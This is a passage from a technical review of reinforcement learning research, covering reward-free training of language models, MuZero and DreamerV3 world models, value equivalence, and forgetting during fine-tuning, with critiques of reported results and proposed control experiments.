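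In the unrewarded phase, nobody checks the answers, and every answer gets an advantage of 1. Xiong and colleagues reason that without rewards, all answers should count equally, but an advantage of zero would also treat them equally. Ordinary GRPO gives zero when all rewards are the same, because no reward differs from the mean, and the model then learns nothing from the answers. Setting the advantage to 1 trains the model on its own answers, whether or not they are correct.

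The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Unrewarded phase only | Reward throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

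All six models improved without reward and ended up performing slightly better with both an unrewarded and a rewarded phase than with reward throughout. Xiong and colleagues propose that the unrewarded phase lets a model organize task knowledge without the bias that rewards introduce.

Xiong and colleagues found larger effects in models that operate phone and computer interfaces. On GUI-Odyssey, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, a 3B model got 34.8 percent of steps right when trained with reward throughout and 41.4 percent when trained with both an unrewarded and a rewarded phase. A 7B model went from 38.3 to 41.4 percent. These results support the claim most strongly. But the unrewarded phase alone raised only the 3B model's score, from 27.3 to 31.4 percent, and slightly lowered the 7B model's, from 34.5 to 33.4 percent. The researchers suggest that weaker models are easier to change because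 stronger ones start with a more settled policy.

### Why the scores may have risen

The comparison with rats is weak because the unrewarded phase gives the model so little to learn from. A rat that turns left in a maze sees where the turn leads, whereas the model answers problems without observing any consequences. Apart from the problems themselves, it can draw only on earlier training. The phase may bring out knowledge the model already had, but it isn't exploration of an unfamiliar environment.

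The Llama scores suggest that the models already had some of this knowledge but didn't show it in the test. Before training, the 8B model averaged only 9.4, about half the score of the 3B model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, its score rose from 23.0 to 64.4 after the unrewarded phase. Many of its original answers were probably correct but in a form that the grader didn't recognize, or it often failed to finish, since a model is unlikely to learn that much arithmetic from unchecked answers. The prompts also support this explanation. The Llama prompts didn't say how to present the answer, while the Qwen prompts asked for it in a box, and the Qwen averages rose by only 2.4 to 3.0 points.

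Even those gains are uncertain. Xiong and colleagues report results from the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, with the highest average score on the test benchmarks. The original model has only one score, so choosing the best of several checkpoints favors the trained model. Some benchmarks are also very small. One problem is worth 2.5 points on AMC23 and 3.3 points on AIME24, which both use problems from mathematics competitions. For each of the three Qwen models, most of the unrewarded gain came from four or five additional correct answers on one of these two tests.

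The same applies to the final comparison. The largest advantage for two-phase training, 3.1 points for Qwen 1.5B, would shrink to about 0.6 without five competition problems. Llama 3B's advantage of 0.4 depends on four such problems, and the model did worse with two-phase training on three of the four other benchmarks. All six differences favour two-phase training, which is some evidence for it, since that would happen only once in 64 times if each were a coin toss. But Xiong and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. They list 500 steps for each type of training and don't say whether the two-phase models trained for 1,000, which would also have given them more checkpoints to choose from.

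Xiong and colleagues also prove two theorems that are meant to explain the unrewarded gains. The theorems give the probability of each token after an ideal update:

new probability = min( (1 + ε) × current probability, τ × reference probability ).

Here ε limits how much a token's probability can rise in one update, and τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theorems assume that the model has already moved from the reference towards better tokens, so that the better a token is, the higher the ratio of its current probability to its reference probability. Under this assumption, the updated model does at least as well as the reference.

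This doesn't explain how a model starts to improve. If it starts out identical to the reference, every ratio is 1 and the ideal update changes nothing. Suppose the model has already improved and gives a good token a probability of 0.8 and a bad one 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5. With ε = 0.2, the formula yields 0.76 and 0.24. The updated model is better than the reference but worse than it was before the update. This contradicts one of the proofs, which also claims an improvement over the current model.

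The gains must therefore come from something the ideal update leaves out. One possible source is answer length. The published training formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a 100-token answer counts three times as much as one in a 300-token answer. With a constant advantage and no such division, the expected changes from the first update after sampling would cancel out, since making one answer more likely makes the others less likely. The division makes the update favour short answers. The proofs treat length as a constant, but it varies between answers. Shorter answers could help a model that tends to ramble or run into the 3,072-token limit.

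Another possible explanation is that the model becomes more consistent. With only four answers per problem, the changes don't cancel exactly, and over many updates the model may settle on one of the answers it already gives, usually a common one. This raises the score on problems where the most common answer is correct. Neither effect requires the model to learn any new mathematics.

### How to tell latent learning from a head start

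*Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026) measures latent learning by the agent's success at the moment reward appears and its success on routes it hasn't used before.

Success on the first rewarded trial is good evidence of latent learning only if the agent wasn't already performing well. If Llama 8B scored 22 on the first rewarded step, that score would reflect improvement it had already shown before the reward. If learning is latent, performance should improve slightly during the unrewarded phase and sharply as soon as the reward makes the knowledge useful. The best score from a whole run can't show when the improvement happened, so researchers would have to test a language model after every few rewarded updates and compare its learning curve with that of a model rewarded from the start.

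If an agent succeeds on a route it has never tried, it cannot have only strengthened something it was already doing. Lampinen and colleagues' mazes allow this test because they contain objects the agent had never set out for. The equivalent for a language model would be a problem that requires a fact it encountered only in the unrewarded phase, such as an entry in a new codebook. Failure is harder to interpret, since successor agents can fail detour tests even after learning a great deal without reward.

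Matched controls can then test the other explanations for the gains in language models.

| Control | Result expected from latent learning | Result expected otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded phase on unrelated questions with the same answer format | Little or no gain | A similar gain, if the phase mainly teaches format or brevity |
| Grading by content, whatever the form of the answer | The gain remains | Most of the gain disappears, if the phase mainly teaches format |
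| Reward throughout, for the same total number of steps | Two-phase training stays ahead | The lead disappears, if it came from longer training |

Each comparison would need several runs, with the checkpoint chosen using a separate set of questions. The control with unrelated questions has a precedent in Haney's 1931 experiment, where the control rats got used to handling and confinement but had no chance to learn the maze.

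## What a world model stores when reward helps to train it

Plan2Explore's world model learns to predict images, so a reward can affect it only by changing what the agent sees. Other world models learn partly or entirely from reward. An agent can still run such a model forward without acting, but the training task may determine which facts about the environment the model stores.

### Predicting observations and predicting reward

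MuZero is the best-known model trained on reward alone. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced it as three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The function h turns the observations so far into a latent state, g predicts the reward and the next latent state for a chosen action, and f predicts a policy and a value. Before each move, the agent searches through possible action sequences by applying g and f repeatedly.

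During training, MuZero runs its model for a few steps along a recorded episode. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted policy with how often the search tried each action, and the predicted value with the rewards that followed plus an estimate of later rewards. No part of the training compares a latent state with an observation, so two situations can share a latent state if they lead to the same rewards, values and search results.

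*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader objective for DreamerV3. The model learns to reconstruct the agent's observations and to predict the reward, the next latent state and whether the episode continues.

This difference matters most when there is no reward. Suppose MuZero explored Tolman's maze for ten days without food. Every reward would be zero, and the network would learn to predict a value of zero everywhere. The search would then value all actions equally, so it would mostly reproduce the policy network's output. A model that gave the whole maze a single latent state would make no prediction errors. Although MuZero has a model, it would learn no more about the layout than a Q-learner would.

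An intrinsic reward would give MuZero something to predict, and so would an extra training objective. EfficientZero, a later version, adds the term

(z_{t+1} − M(z_t, a_t))²,

according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. Here z is the latent state and M the model's prediction of the next one. This term requires no reward. On its own, though, it would also be zero if every observation had the same latent state.

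### Two rooms that differ in colour

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what a model needs in order to be useful for planning. A planner uses its model to calculate updates of the form

T_π v(s) = expected value of r + γv(s′),

where v is a function that gives each state a value and the policy π chooses the action in s. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that uses only those policies and functions can keep whichever model is simpler.

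Suppose a hall has two doors. The left one leads to a red room and the right one to a blue room, and both rooms contain food worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, each door is worth 0.9. Now consider a model in which the left door leads to the red room with probability p and to the blue room otherwise. It values the left door at

0.9 × [ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 ] = 0.9,

whatever p is. Even a model that has the doors the wrong way round is value equivalent to the true one. MuZero can go further, because it learns its own latent states and may use the same one for both rooms.

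Later, the designer removes the food from the red room. The left door is now worth 0 and the right door 0.9. If the agent has merged the rooms and visits them equally often, it learns that the merged room has an average reward of 0.5, so it values both doors at 0.45. More planning can't help, because the model no longer contains the difference between the rooms. The agent has to learn that difference from new experience, or from old observations if it kept them.

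The model would have stored the difference if the agent's earlier tasks had required it. Suppose the agent had also needed to plan with a value of 0 for the red room and 1 for the blue one. The model's value for the left door would be 0.9 × (1 − p). The correct value is 0, so p would have to be 1.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions never increases the number of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. This can take many value functions. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 transition probabilities that can vary independently. Even with policies that cover every action, ten independent value functions can leave up to 36,000 of these undetermined, and determining them all takes 100. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds no constraint, much as successor features can't express a reward outside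 their span.

However, value equivalence doesn't have to involve a particular task. In some of their experiments, Grimm and colleagues used value functions that were either the features from which the agent builds its value estimates or randomly generated neural networks. A designer could choose such functions before any reward exists. MuZero's model depends on its task because the values it learns to predict come from that task's reward.

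### What it costs to predict everything

A model can be trained to predict observations without choosing a task, but this can waste its capacity. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained by maximum likelihood, which fit the observed transitions as closely as possible regardless of how the agent will use the model. Both kinds learned from the same data, collected by taking random actions. The researchers limited the models' capacity, trained a policy with each model, and tested the policies in the real environment.

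The value-equivalent models produced better policies than maximum-likelihood models in a four-room maze, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task. In the maze and the ball game, where the experiments used the value functions of random policies, the advantage was largest when model capacity was most limited. A maximum-likelihood model uses some of its capacity on transitions that don't affect the task. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes the same criticism of classical model learning.

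Predicting images also favours information that affects many pixels. If the training error is a sum over the pixels of a 64 by 64 image, an object of 2 by 2 pixels accounts for about 0.1 percent of them, while a change of wallpaper could affect half. A model with too little capacity to store both may therefore store the wallpaper and leave out the object, even if the object is a key that the agent will need later.

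Hafner and colleagues note that complex scenes contain details unnecessary for control, while in simple graphics a single pixel can matter. Earlier world models needed different settings for the two cases, but DreamerV3 uses the same settings for both. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. During reward-free pretraining, the designer may not yet know which properties those are.

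### How MuZero's model handles unfamiliar behaviour

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model can evaluate behaviour that differs from the agent's own. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game *Breakout*. They saved copies of each agent during training. To test a model, they gave it a state and a sequence of actions, added up the discounted rewards it predicted, and measured how far this total was from the true one.

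When the agent's own policy chose the actions, the errors were close to zero over short sequences. They grew as the sequences lengthened to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in *Breakout*, the number of steps the models ran during training. So the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the behaviour that produced its training data.

The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and every possible sequence of four actions in the other two environments. In all three environments and throughout training, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

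Models saved early in training also made large errors about the same agent's later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning, because an agent can't find a better policy by searching a model that doesn't predict the policy will do better. The effect was less clear in Breakout, possibly because the policies earned similar rewards over only five steps.

He and colleagues examined how much the model contributes to planning by removing the value network from the search and, in some tests, the policy network's guidance too. Without guidance, search in Cart Pole did much worse with the learned model than with the true one. In Lunar Lander and *Breakout*, unguided search with the learned model failed completely. Guided search did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in *Breakout*. The researchers suggest that guidance helps partly by keeping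 the search close to actions the agent often takes, where the model is more accurate.

This is a bad sign for reuse, since a new reward may require actions the agent rarely took. But the evidence is indirect, because He and colleagues never changed the reward. It is also unclear whether the errors came from training on reward or from a lack of data about unusual actions. A model trained to predict images might have the same weakness if it learned from the same episodes. He and colleagues leave that comparison to future work, though they suspect richer training signals would help when data is scarce.

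### Removing one training signal from DreamerV3

Hafner and colleagues compared the two training signals on 14 tasks. Neural networks learn from gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce an error. In one version of DreamerV3, the researchers stopped the gradients from reward and value prediction before they reached the part of the network that forms the latent state. The reward predictor could still learn to use the latent state, but it couldn't influence what the state contained. In another version, they stopped the gradients from reconstruction instead, so reward and value prediction still shaped the latent state.

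DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Hafner and colleagues contrast this with earlier algorithms, which often learned only from task-specific signals, and suggest that later versions could pretrain on data without rewards.

One likely reason is that observations provide much more information than rewards. In the *Minecraft* experiments from the same paper, each image contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, while the reward is a single number, usually zero. The agent can earn a reward for each of 12 items once per episode, and an episode can last 36,000 steps. Apart from small rewards for gaining or losing health, a model that always predicted zero would be right on at least 35,988 steps of a full-length episode.

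The result doesn't mean that every agent needs reconstruction. MuZero plays board games at a superhuman level without it. NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, the alternatives that Keller and colleagues tested, replace it with other objectives that don't use reward. DreamerV3's other settings were chosen for an agent that reconstructs its observations, so removing reconstruction may hurt DreamerV3 unusually badly.

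The test also used the same task for training and evaluation. It shows that DreamerV3 can learn a task well without reward shaping its latent state, but it doesn't measure how much information about other tasks the latent state would lose if reward did shape it.

### Training loss and experience

Reward can affect a model through the training loss, which determines what differences the network learns to keep. It can also affect the model through experience, because an agent that seeks reward visits some places more than others.

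Suppose the agent in the two-room example has a model that predicts every pixel. This model would record the colours of both rooms if the agent visited them. But if the agent first finds food behind the left door and keeps returning there, it may never see the blue room. When the designer later rewards only the blue room, this agent does no better than the one that merged the rooms. Its problem is easier to fix, though, because it only has to try the other door. The agent that merged the rooms has already visited both and still has to learn to tell them apart.

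The experiments differ in which of these effects they can isolate.

| Comparison | Training loss | Experience | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value equivalence against maximum likelihood (Grimm and colleagues) | Different | Same random data | Loss |
| DreamerV3 with different gradients stopped (Hafner and colleagues) | Different | Each agent seeks the task reward | Mainly loss |
| Plan2Explore against random movement | Same | Different | Experience |
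| Plan2Explore against Dreamer trained to run forward | Possibly different | Different | Neither |
| MuZero on likely and unlikely actions (He and colleagues) | Same, based on reward | Same, from a reward-seeking agent | Neither |

Grimm and colleagues best isolate the effect of the loss, because both of their models learned from identical data. In the DreamerV3 test, the data also differ, because an agent that learns less from its training signal acts differently.

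Plan2Explore outperformed an agent that moved randomly, even though both trained the same kind of world model without a task reward. The gap shows how much experience matters on its own, and that a loss that ignores reward can't make up for poor data. It doesn't measure the effect of seeking a task reward.

Limited experience may also explain why Dreamer's model helped so little with other movements after the agent had learned to run forward. The DreamerV3 result makes limited experience a more likely explanation than the training loss, though that test used a later version of Dreamer and different tasks. Similar caution applies to Keller and colleagues' comparison with an agent trained to stand.

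A better experiment would collect one set of data with a reward-seeking agent and another of the same size with an exploring agent. Researchers would train two models on each set, one to predict observations and the other to predict only reward and value. They would then give all four models the same new reward. The exploring agent's data would need reward labels for the old task, but the agent needn't use them to decide where to go.

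### Learning many goals instead of none

If more value functions leave fewer equivalent models, training on many tasks might preserve as much information as training on none. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result, that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. An observer can recover this model from how the agent responds to different goals, without looking inside the agent.

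Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities don't change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the full state. It receives a goal as input and always chooses the same action for the same goal and history.
- A goal can require up to n subgoals in order, or offer a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

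The proof recovers the transition probabilities by giving the agent choices. Suppose an action leads to the blue room with an unknown probability P, and the agent will try it 100 times, returning to the start after each attempt. The agent can succeed by reaching the blue room at most r times or by reaching it more than r times, and its actions reveal which option it chose. If P is 0.3, an optimal agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches when r reaches about 30. An observer can therefore estimate P by repeating the test with different values of r.

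For an imperfect agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / [ (n − 1)(1 − δ) ] ).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, this limit is about 0.11 for 50 subgoals and 0.024 for 1,000. Rare transitions are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the limit for 50 subgoals is about 0.021, or twice P, so an agent can meet the theorem's conditions without knowing much about rare events.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next step without revealing anything useful about the environment's transition probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed.

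They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from data collected by a random policy, and those with more data could handle longer sequences of subgoals. The models recovered from them were also more accurate, with average error falling roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, so the method can work in cases the theorem doesn't cover. But more data would improve both an agent's competence and its model, so the experiment doesn't show that practising many goals teaches an agent about its environment.

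The number of tasks matters less than whether they require different information. If none of a thousand rewards depends on whether a room is red or blue, the agent has no reason to remember the room's colour. Richens and colleagues note that the proof requires the agent to be competent at only a small subset of the possible goals, but those goals involve particular states and the outcomes of particular actions. Choosing training tasks that cover every relevant difference is much the same problem as choosing features for an agent without a task.

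The theorem also doesn't show how an agent can become this competent. The agent may need many rewarded tasks to learn what it could have learned by exploring without reward. Richens and colleagues add that their result shows only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Lampinen and colleagues' networks likewise stored facts that they couldn't always use.

The requirement that the agent see the full state excludes many realistic environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this limitation. The original result also concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changes in the environment itself requires more knowledge, including which variables cause changes in others.

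## What survives further training on a reward

An agent that explored without reward may have learned far more than its first task requires. How it trains on that task determines whether it can still use that knowledge for a second one. If the designer freezes the world model, its predictions stay the same, and training changes only the reward predictor, the value network and the policy. If the agent fine-tunes the model, the model changes to fit new experience, most of which comes from the part of the environment where the task takes place. Gradients from reward and value prediction also change the model unless the designer blocks them.

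Training on narrow experience can damage what a model knows about other places. Suppose a model predicts how many centimetres a robot slides after a push. It has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and predicts w₁ + w₂ on tiles and w₁ on carpet. After exploration the weights are 2 and 1, so it predicts 3 cm on tiles and 2 cm on carpet. The carpet prediction is right, but the true distance on tiles is 4 cm.

The first task keeps the robot on the tiles. Both weights contribute equally to the error there, so gradient descent raises both equally, to 2.5 and 1.5. The model now correctly predicts 4 on tiles, but its prediction for carpet has risen to 2.5, even though the robot never went there during this task. If the agent had also rehearsed its old steps on carpet, the weights would have settled at 2 and 2, which give the right predictions for both surfaces.

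The agent can also lose the steps it stored during exploration, because a replay buffer of fixed size usually discards its oldest entries to make room for new ones. With a buffer the size of Keller and colleagues', the 500,000 steps of fine-tuning in Craftax would probably replace all of them.

An agent that keeps its model and buffer may still do badly if its policy stops visiting places it needs data about. For example, an agent that has learned to stay on the tiles collects no new data about the carpet, so its model's errors about the carpet go uncorrected.

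### When the policy forgets and the model doesn't

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, examined which part of a DreamerV3 agent forgets. The agent learned small grid-world tasks one after another, from images and with rewards throughout. With no old experience to replay, its score on the first task fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27 after it learned a second. Nijjer then trained agents on four tasks with a replay buffer that kept all their past experience. In all three runs, the agents retained three of the tasks, but their score on the remaining one, which involved crossing a room divided by walls, ended between 0.25 and 0.51.

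Nijjer compared saved copies of these agents part by part. On the forgotten task, the reward predictor in the final copy distinguished successful steps from unrewarded ones about as well as it had just after the agent learned the task. The model still predicted when episodes would end, and its value estimates had not fallen.

If the model still encoded the task, the agent should have been able to relearn it without acting in the environment. Nijjer froze the model and retrained only the policy, using imagined trajectories. Dreamer's usual method failed in all three runs, though in one the score reached 0.84 before falling to 0.38. Another method succeeded in all three runs within 7,500 updates. It scored imagined trajectories with the frozen reward and value networks, then trained the policy to copy the actions in the highest-scoring quarter.

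The probes covered rewards, values and episode endings, but did not directly measure how well the model predicted movement. The recovery suggests it predicted movement well enough. Still, this single-author study used small grid worlds with three runs per condition, and the agents had learned every task from reward.

The result also depends on replay. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied pretrained agents that, as Nijjer points out, had no world model or stored data. These agents got worse in states they had learned to handle in pretraining but did not visit early in fine-tuning. For example, an agent could lose its skill at the later levels of a game while it practised the first ones. Standard methods for retaining old knowledge raised the best score by a neural network in one setting of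 the dungeon game *NetHack* from 5,000 points to over 10,000. These agents had to preserve skilled behaviour rather than a record of an environment they had explored without a task.

### Fine-tuning on data without reward labels

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* comes closer to reward-free pretraining. The researchers assembled 60,000 trajectories without reward labels, or about 10 million steps, from six simulated robot bodies. They removed the task-related parts of a Dreamer-style training objective and enlarged the model to 280 million weights. They also padded the shorter action vectors with zeros so that one model could work for several bodies.

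The data had no reward labels, but much of it still depended on reward. For five of the bodies, curiosity-driven agents had collected 10,000 trajectories. The other 50,000 came from agents trained with rewards to control a robot arm in Meta-World, a set of 50 manipulation tasks. The researchers added noise to those agents' actions so that the data would include failures as well as successes.

Naive fine-tuning, the first method tried, sets the old data aside. On many tasks, it was no faster than learning from scratch. Pretraining alone gave promising results when the old data came from varied exploration, as with the running walker, but it failed on the arm tasks, where the old data were narrower.

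The researchers blame distribution shift, meaning that the data from early fine-tuning differ from the data used in pretraining. They illustrate it with a task in which the arm has to place an object on a shelf. At first the agent rarely gets near the shelf, which causes several problems:

- The model may predict poorly in the unfamiliar situations that the agent does encounter.
- Further training on those situations can overwrite what the model knew about the rest of the task.
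- Imagined trajectories start from states in the new buffer, so they rarely reach the shelf even if the model could predict what happens there.

The last problem would occur even if the model forgot nothing. Slow learning after pretraining is therefore not proof of forgetting.

The proposed method keeps using the old data during fine-tuning. It compares the first image of each old trajectory with first images from the new task,

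D = ‖ e(o_new) − e(o_old) ‖,

where e is the pretrained encoder, and retrieves the trajectories with the smallest distances. The world model rehearses these alongside the new data, and they also supply starting points for imagination. A second policy learns to imitate the retrieved trajectories. In some episodes it takes over for a random stretch, which leads the agent to places the model already knows.

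With 150,000 steps per task, this method's combined score across 72 tasks was nearly twice that of DrQ-v2 and DreamerV3 trained from scratch. To match it, those agents needed 500,000 steps on each of the 22 body-control tasks and 1 million on each of the 50 arm tasks, or 3.3 and 6.7 times as many, respectively. Including the 10 million recorded steps, this method used 20.8 million steps in total, about a third of the 61 million needed from scratch.

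Even this leaves out the training of the agents that produced the arm data. Those agents had trained on Meta-World tasks, so imitating their trajectories can pass on behaviour they had learned from reward. The body-control results are cleaner evidence for reward-free pretraining, because the old data came from curiosity-driven agents and rehearsal and guidance still helped on a hard running task.

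### Freezing some of the networks

A designer can also freeze some networks and train the others, but the trained networks have to remain compatible with the frozen ones. In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) pretrained a world model in simulation and then used it to control real robots. On the real robots, they froze the encoder and the reward and value networks, and trained only the dynamics network, which predicts later latent states, on 15 to 30 minutes of data. On a slippery slope, this reduced a four-legged robot's average prediction error from 0.076 to 0.019.

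When Levy and colleagues let the encoder change too, performance collapsed completely because the frozen reward and value networks now received latent states unlike those in their training data. Suppose the first number in a latent state is a peg's distance from its hole, the second is its tilt, and the value network assigns higher values when the first number is smaller. If further training swaps the two numbers, the latent state contains the same information, but the value network now assigns high values to an upright peg, however far it is from the hole. An agent can therefore fail completely without losing any knowledge of its environment.

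This experiment doesn't test whether reward-free knowledge survives, because the simulated data came from policies trained on the task's reward, and the encoder had learned partly by predicting rewards and values.

Freezing the encoder doesn't always keep latent states stable. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) pretrained DreamerV3 agents with rewards and then damaged the simulated robots, for instance by locking a rover's wheel. They froze the encoder and reward predictor and updated the dynamics model without rewards for an hour of robot time, while the policy trained in imagination. Performance improved at first but then became unstable and declined, especially for a spacecraft with failed thrusters and an arm with a bent screwdriver. This happened even though they had cut the model's learning rate to a tenth to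 prevent forgetting.

They suspect that the latent states drifted, and DreamerV3's design makes this plausible. Its encoder and reward predictor both take a recurrent summary of earlier steps as input, and the network that computes this summary was still training, so the frozen networks received changing inputs. The encoder in Levy and colleagues' model uses only the current observation, so the same observation always produces the same latent state.

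If the designer freezes the whole model, everything stays compatible, but the model can't learn. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DreamSAC*, measured the effect of freezing after 2 million steps of reward-free exploration. Some agents trained a new policy inside the frozen model, while others adapted over 500,000 further steps, fine-tuning the model. The table shows results for DreamSAC, which predicts motion from a learned energy function, and for a DreamerV3 agent that explored with random network distillation.

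| Test | DreamSAC, frozen | DreamSAC, fine-tuned | DreamerV3, frozen | DreamerV3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching an unfamiliar goal | 934 | 968 | 893 | 927 |
| Walking in 1.5 times normal gravity | 125 | 500 | 87 | 168 |
| Running with twice the friction | 28 | 120 | 9 | 97 |

When only the goal was new, agents with a frozen model scored within 4 percent of those that could adapt. When gravity or friction changed, the agents with a frozen model scored 48 to 90 percent lower than the others. Some of this gap may come from the additional task experience rather than changes to the model.

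Freezing can also hurt performance when the physics stays the same. In the study that used unlabelled data, fine-tuning the whole model worked better on a quadruped walking task than fine-tuning only parts of it, probably because the pretraining data had not covered every movement that walking requires. A frozen model is sufficient for a new reward only if exploration has already covered the movements needed to earn it.

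### A before-and-after test

None of these experiments measures how much of a reward-free model survives its first task. A direct test would have five steps:

1. The agent explores without reward. The researchers save its world model, replay buffer and exploration policy, and set aside some trajectories for testing.
2. They choose reward A, which requires only part of the environment, and reward B, which requires a different part.
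3. They fine-tune a copy of the agent on A and save all its parts again.
4. They compare the two world models on the test trajectories, separately for states that matter for A and states that don't. They measure errors in predicted observations, because the two models may encode the same state differently.
5. They give both models new reward, value and policy networks, train these on B with the same data, and compare the scores.

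The fifth step tests whether any forgetting matters. A model might forget the colour of a wall, which would raise its prediction error without affecting performance on B. The researchers should keep both models frozen at first, because fine-tuning on B could quickly repair the damage and hide it.

Researchers could then identify what was lost by changing one part at a time. The comparison agent would start B with the world model, buffer and policy saved before A. Each other agent would replace just one of these with the version saved after A.

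| Part taken from after training on A | What a lower score on B would indicate |
|---|---|
| World model | The weights lost knowledge that B requires |
| Replay buffer | The agent discarded useful old experience |
| Policy | The agent starts by visiting the wrong states |

Another copy could train on the experience from A, but with the gradients from reward and value prediction blocked. Comparing it with the ordinary copy would separate the effect of the training loss from the effect of narrow experience.

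No study appears to have run this whole test on a model pretrained without reward. The closest is *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Sun, Fu and colleagues trained an agent on one rewarded task in each room of a four-room grid world, discarding the old data after every task. They then mapped the model's prediction accuracy over the whole grid. A model trained in the ordinary way was accurate only near the current task and had forgotten almost everything about the earlier rooms.

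This corresponds to the fourth step. For the fifth, Sun and colleagues tested the models on new rewards. In some of these tasks the agent had to travel between rooms, and in others a simulated body had to switch from one movement to another. The table below gives scores on two of the cheetah tasks after 20 episodes. The middle column shows a version that uses the researchers' own method for retaining knowledge.

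| New task | Ordinary continued training | With the retention method | No earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From jumping to running backward | 74 | 332 | 45 |
| Jumping and running forward at once | 129 | 249 | 183 |

On the second task, the model that had continued training in the ordinary way did worse than one with no earlier training. On the other seven body-control tasks, it did better after 20 episodes, but Sun and colleagues report that over their full learning curves it consistently did worse than a model trained from scratch. Earlier training can therefore help at first but slow learning later, as it did when agents practised too long in imagination before playing Craftax.

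The study can't show what happens to a model built by broad exploration, because its agent started with a rewarded task in a single room. It also doesn't isolate narrow experience as the cause of forgetting, because gradients from reward and value prediction helped train the dynamics in the ordinary agent, while the retention method blocked them.

### What the remedies cost

Freezing is the simplest remedy, but it preserves mistakes along with knowledge. The sliding robot's model would keep predicting 3 centimetres on tiles even if the robot repeatedly slid 4. Levy and colleagues found that unfreezing the value network caused forgetting, but they also warn that a frozen one can limit progress once it no longer distinguishes good behaviour from better behaviour.

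Rehearsal lets the model correct its mistakes without forgetting, but it requires storing earlier data. Ten million colour images of 64 by 64 pixels take up about 123 gigabytes uncompressed, while a model with 280 million weights takes up about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Sun and colleagues add that privacy rules may prohibit a robot in a home or hospital from keeping its recordings.

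Their retention method avoids storing old data. A generative network produces states and actions like those from earlier tasks, and a frozen copy of the old model predicts what follows them. The new model T then learns to minimize

‖s′ − T(s, a)‖² + λ ‖T_old(ŝ, â) − T(ŝ, â)‖².

The first term uses real steps from the current task, and the second uses generated states ŝ and actions â. The constant λ sets how much the old predictions count. A separate policy receives an intrinsic reward for going where the old model predicts well and the current one doesn't, so the agent also revisits places the task would lead it to neglect.

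This method scored best on six of the eight body-control tasks after 20 episodes. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, scored best on the other two. But generated rehearsal trains the generative network partly on its own output, so Sun and colleagues expect the network's memory to become blurry as tasks accumulate.

Rehearsing old experience in the world model doesn't necessarily preserve the policy, as the forgotten wall-crossing task showed. Nijjer therefore also trained the policy on imagined successes from each earlier task after every 2,000 steps on a new one. Agents then kept all four tasks in all three runs, with about 15 percent more computation, and later kept eight. Copying actions from real recorded successes also preserved all four tasks, but the average score on wall-crossing was 0.68, compared with 0.82 using imagined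 successes. The extra computation grows with the number of tasks, and both methods require the old recordings.

Adapters leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights for each task. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, for example, a designer can freeze the million existing weights and add the product of a 1,000-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-1,000 matrix. This adds 16,000 trainable weights, or 1.6 percent of the original number, and removing them restores the original layer exactly. But the agent has to select the right adapter for each situation, and a small adapter may not be able to represent a large change. Orsula and colleagues propose adapters to prevent the late decline in their experiments, but they haven't tested them.

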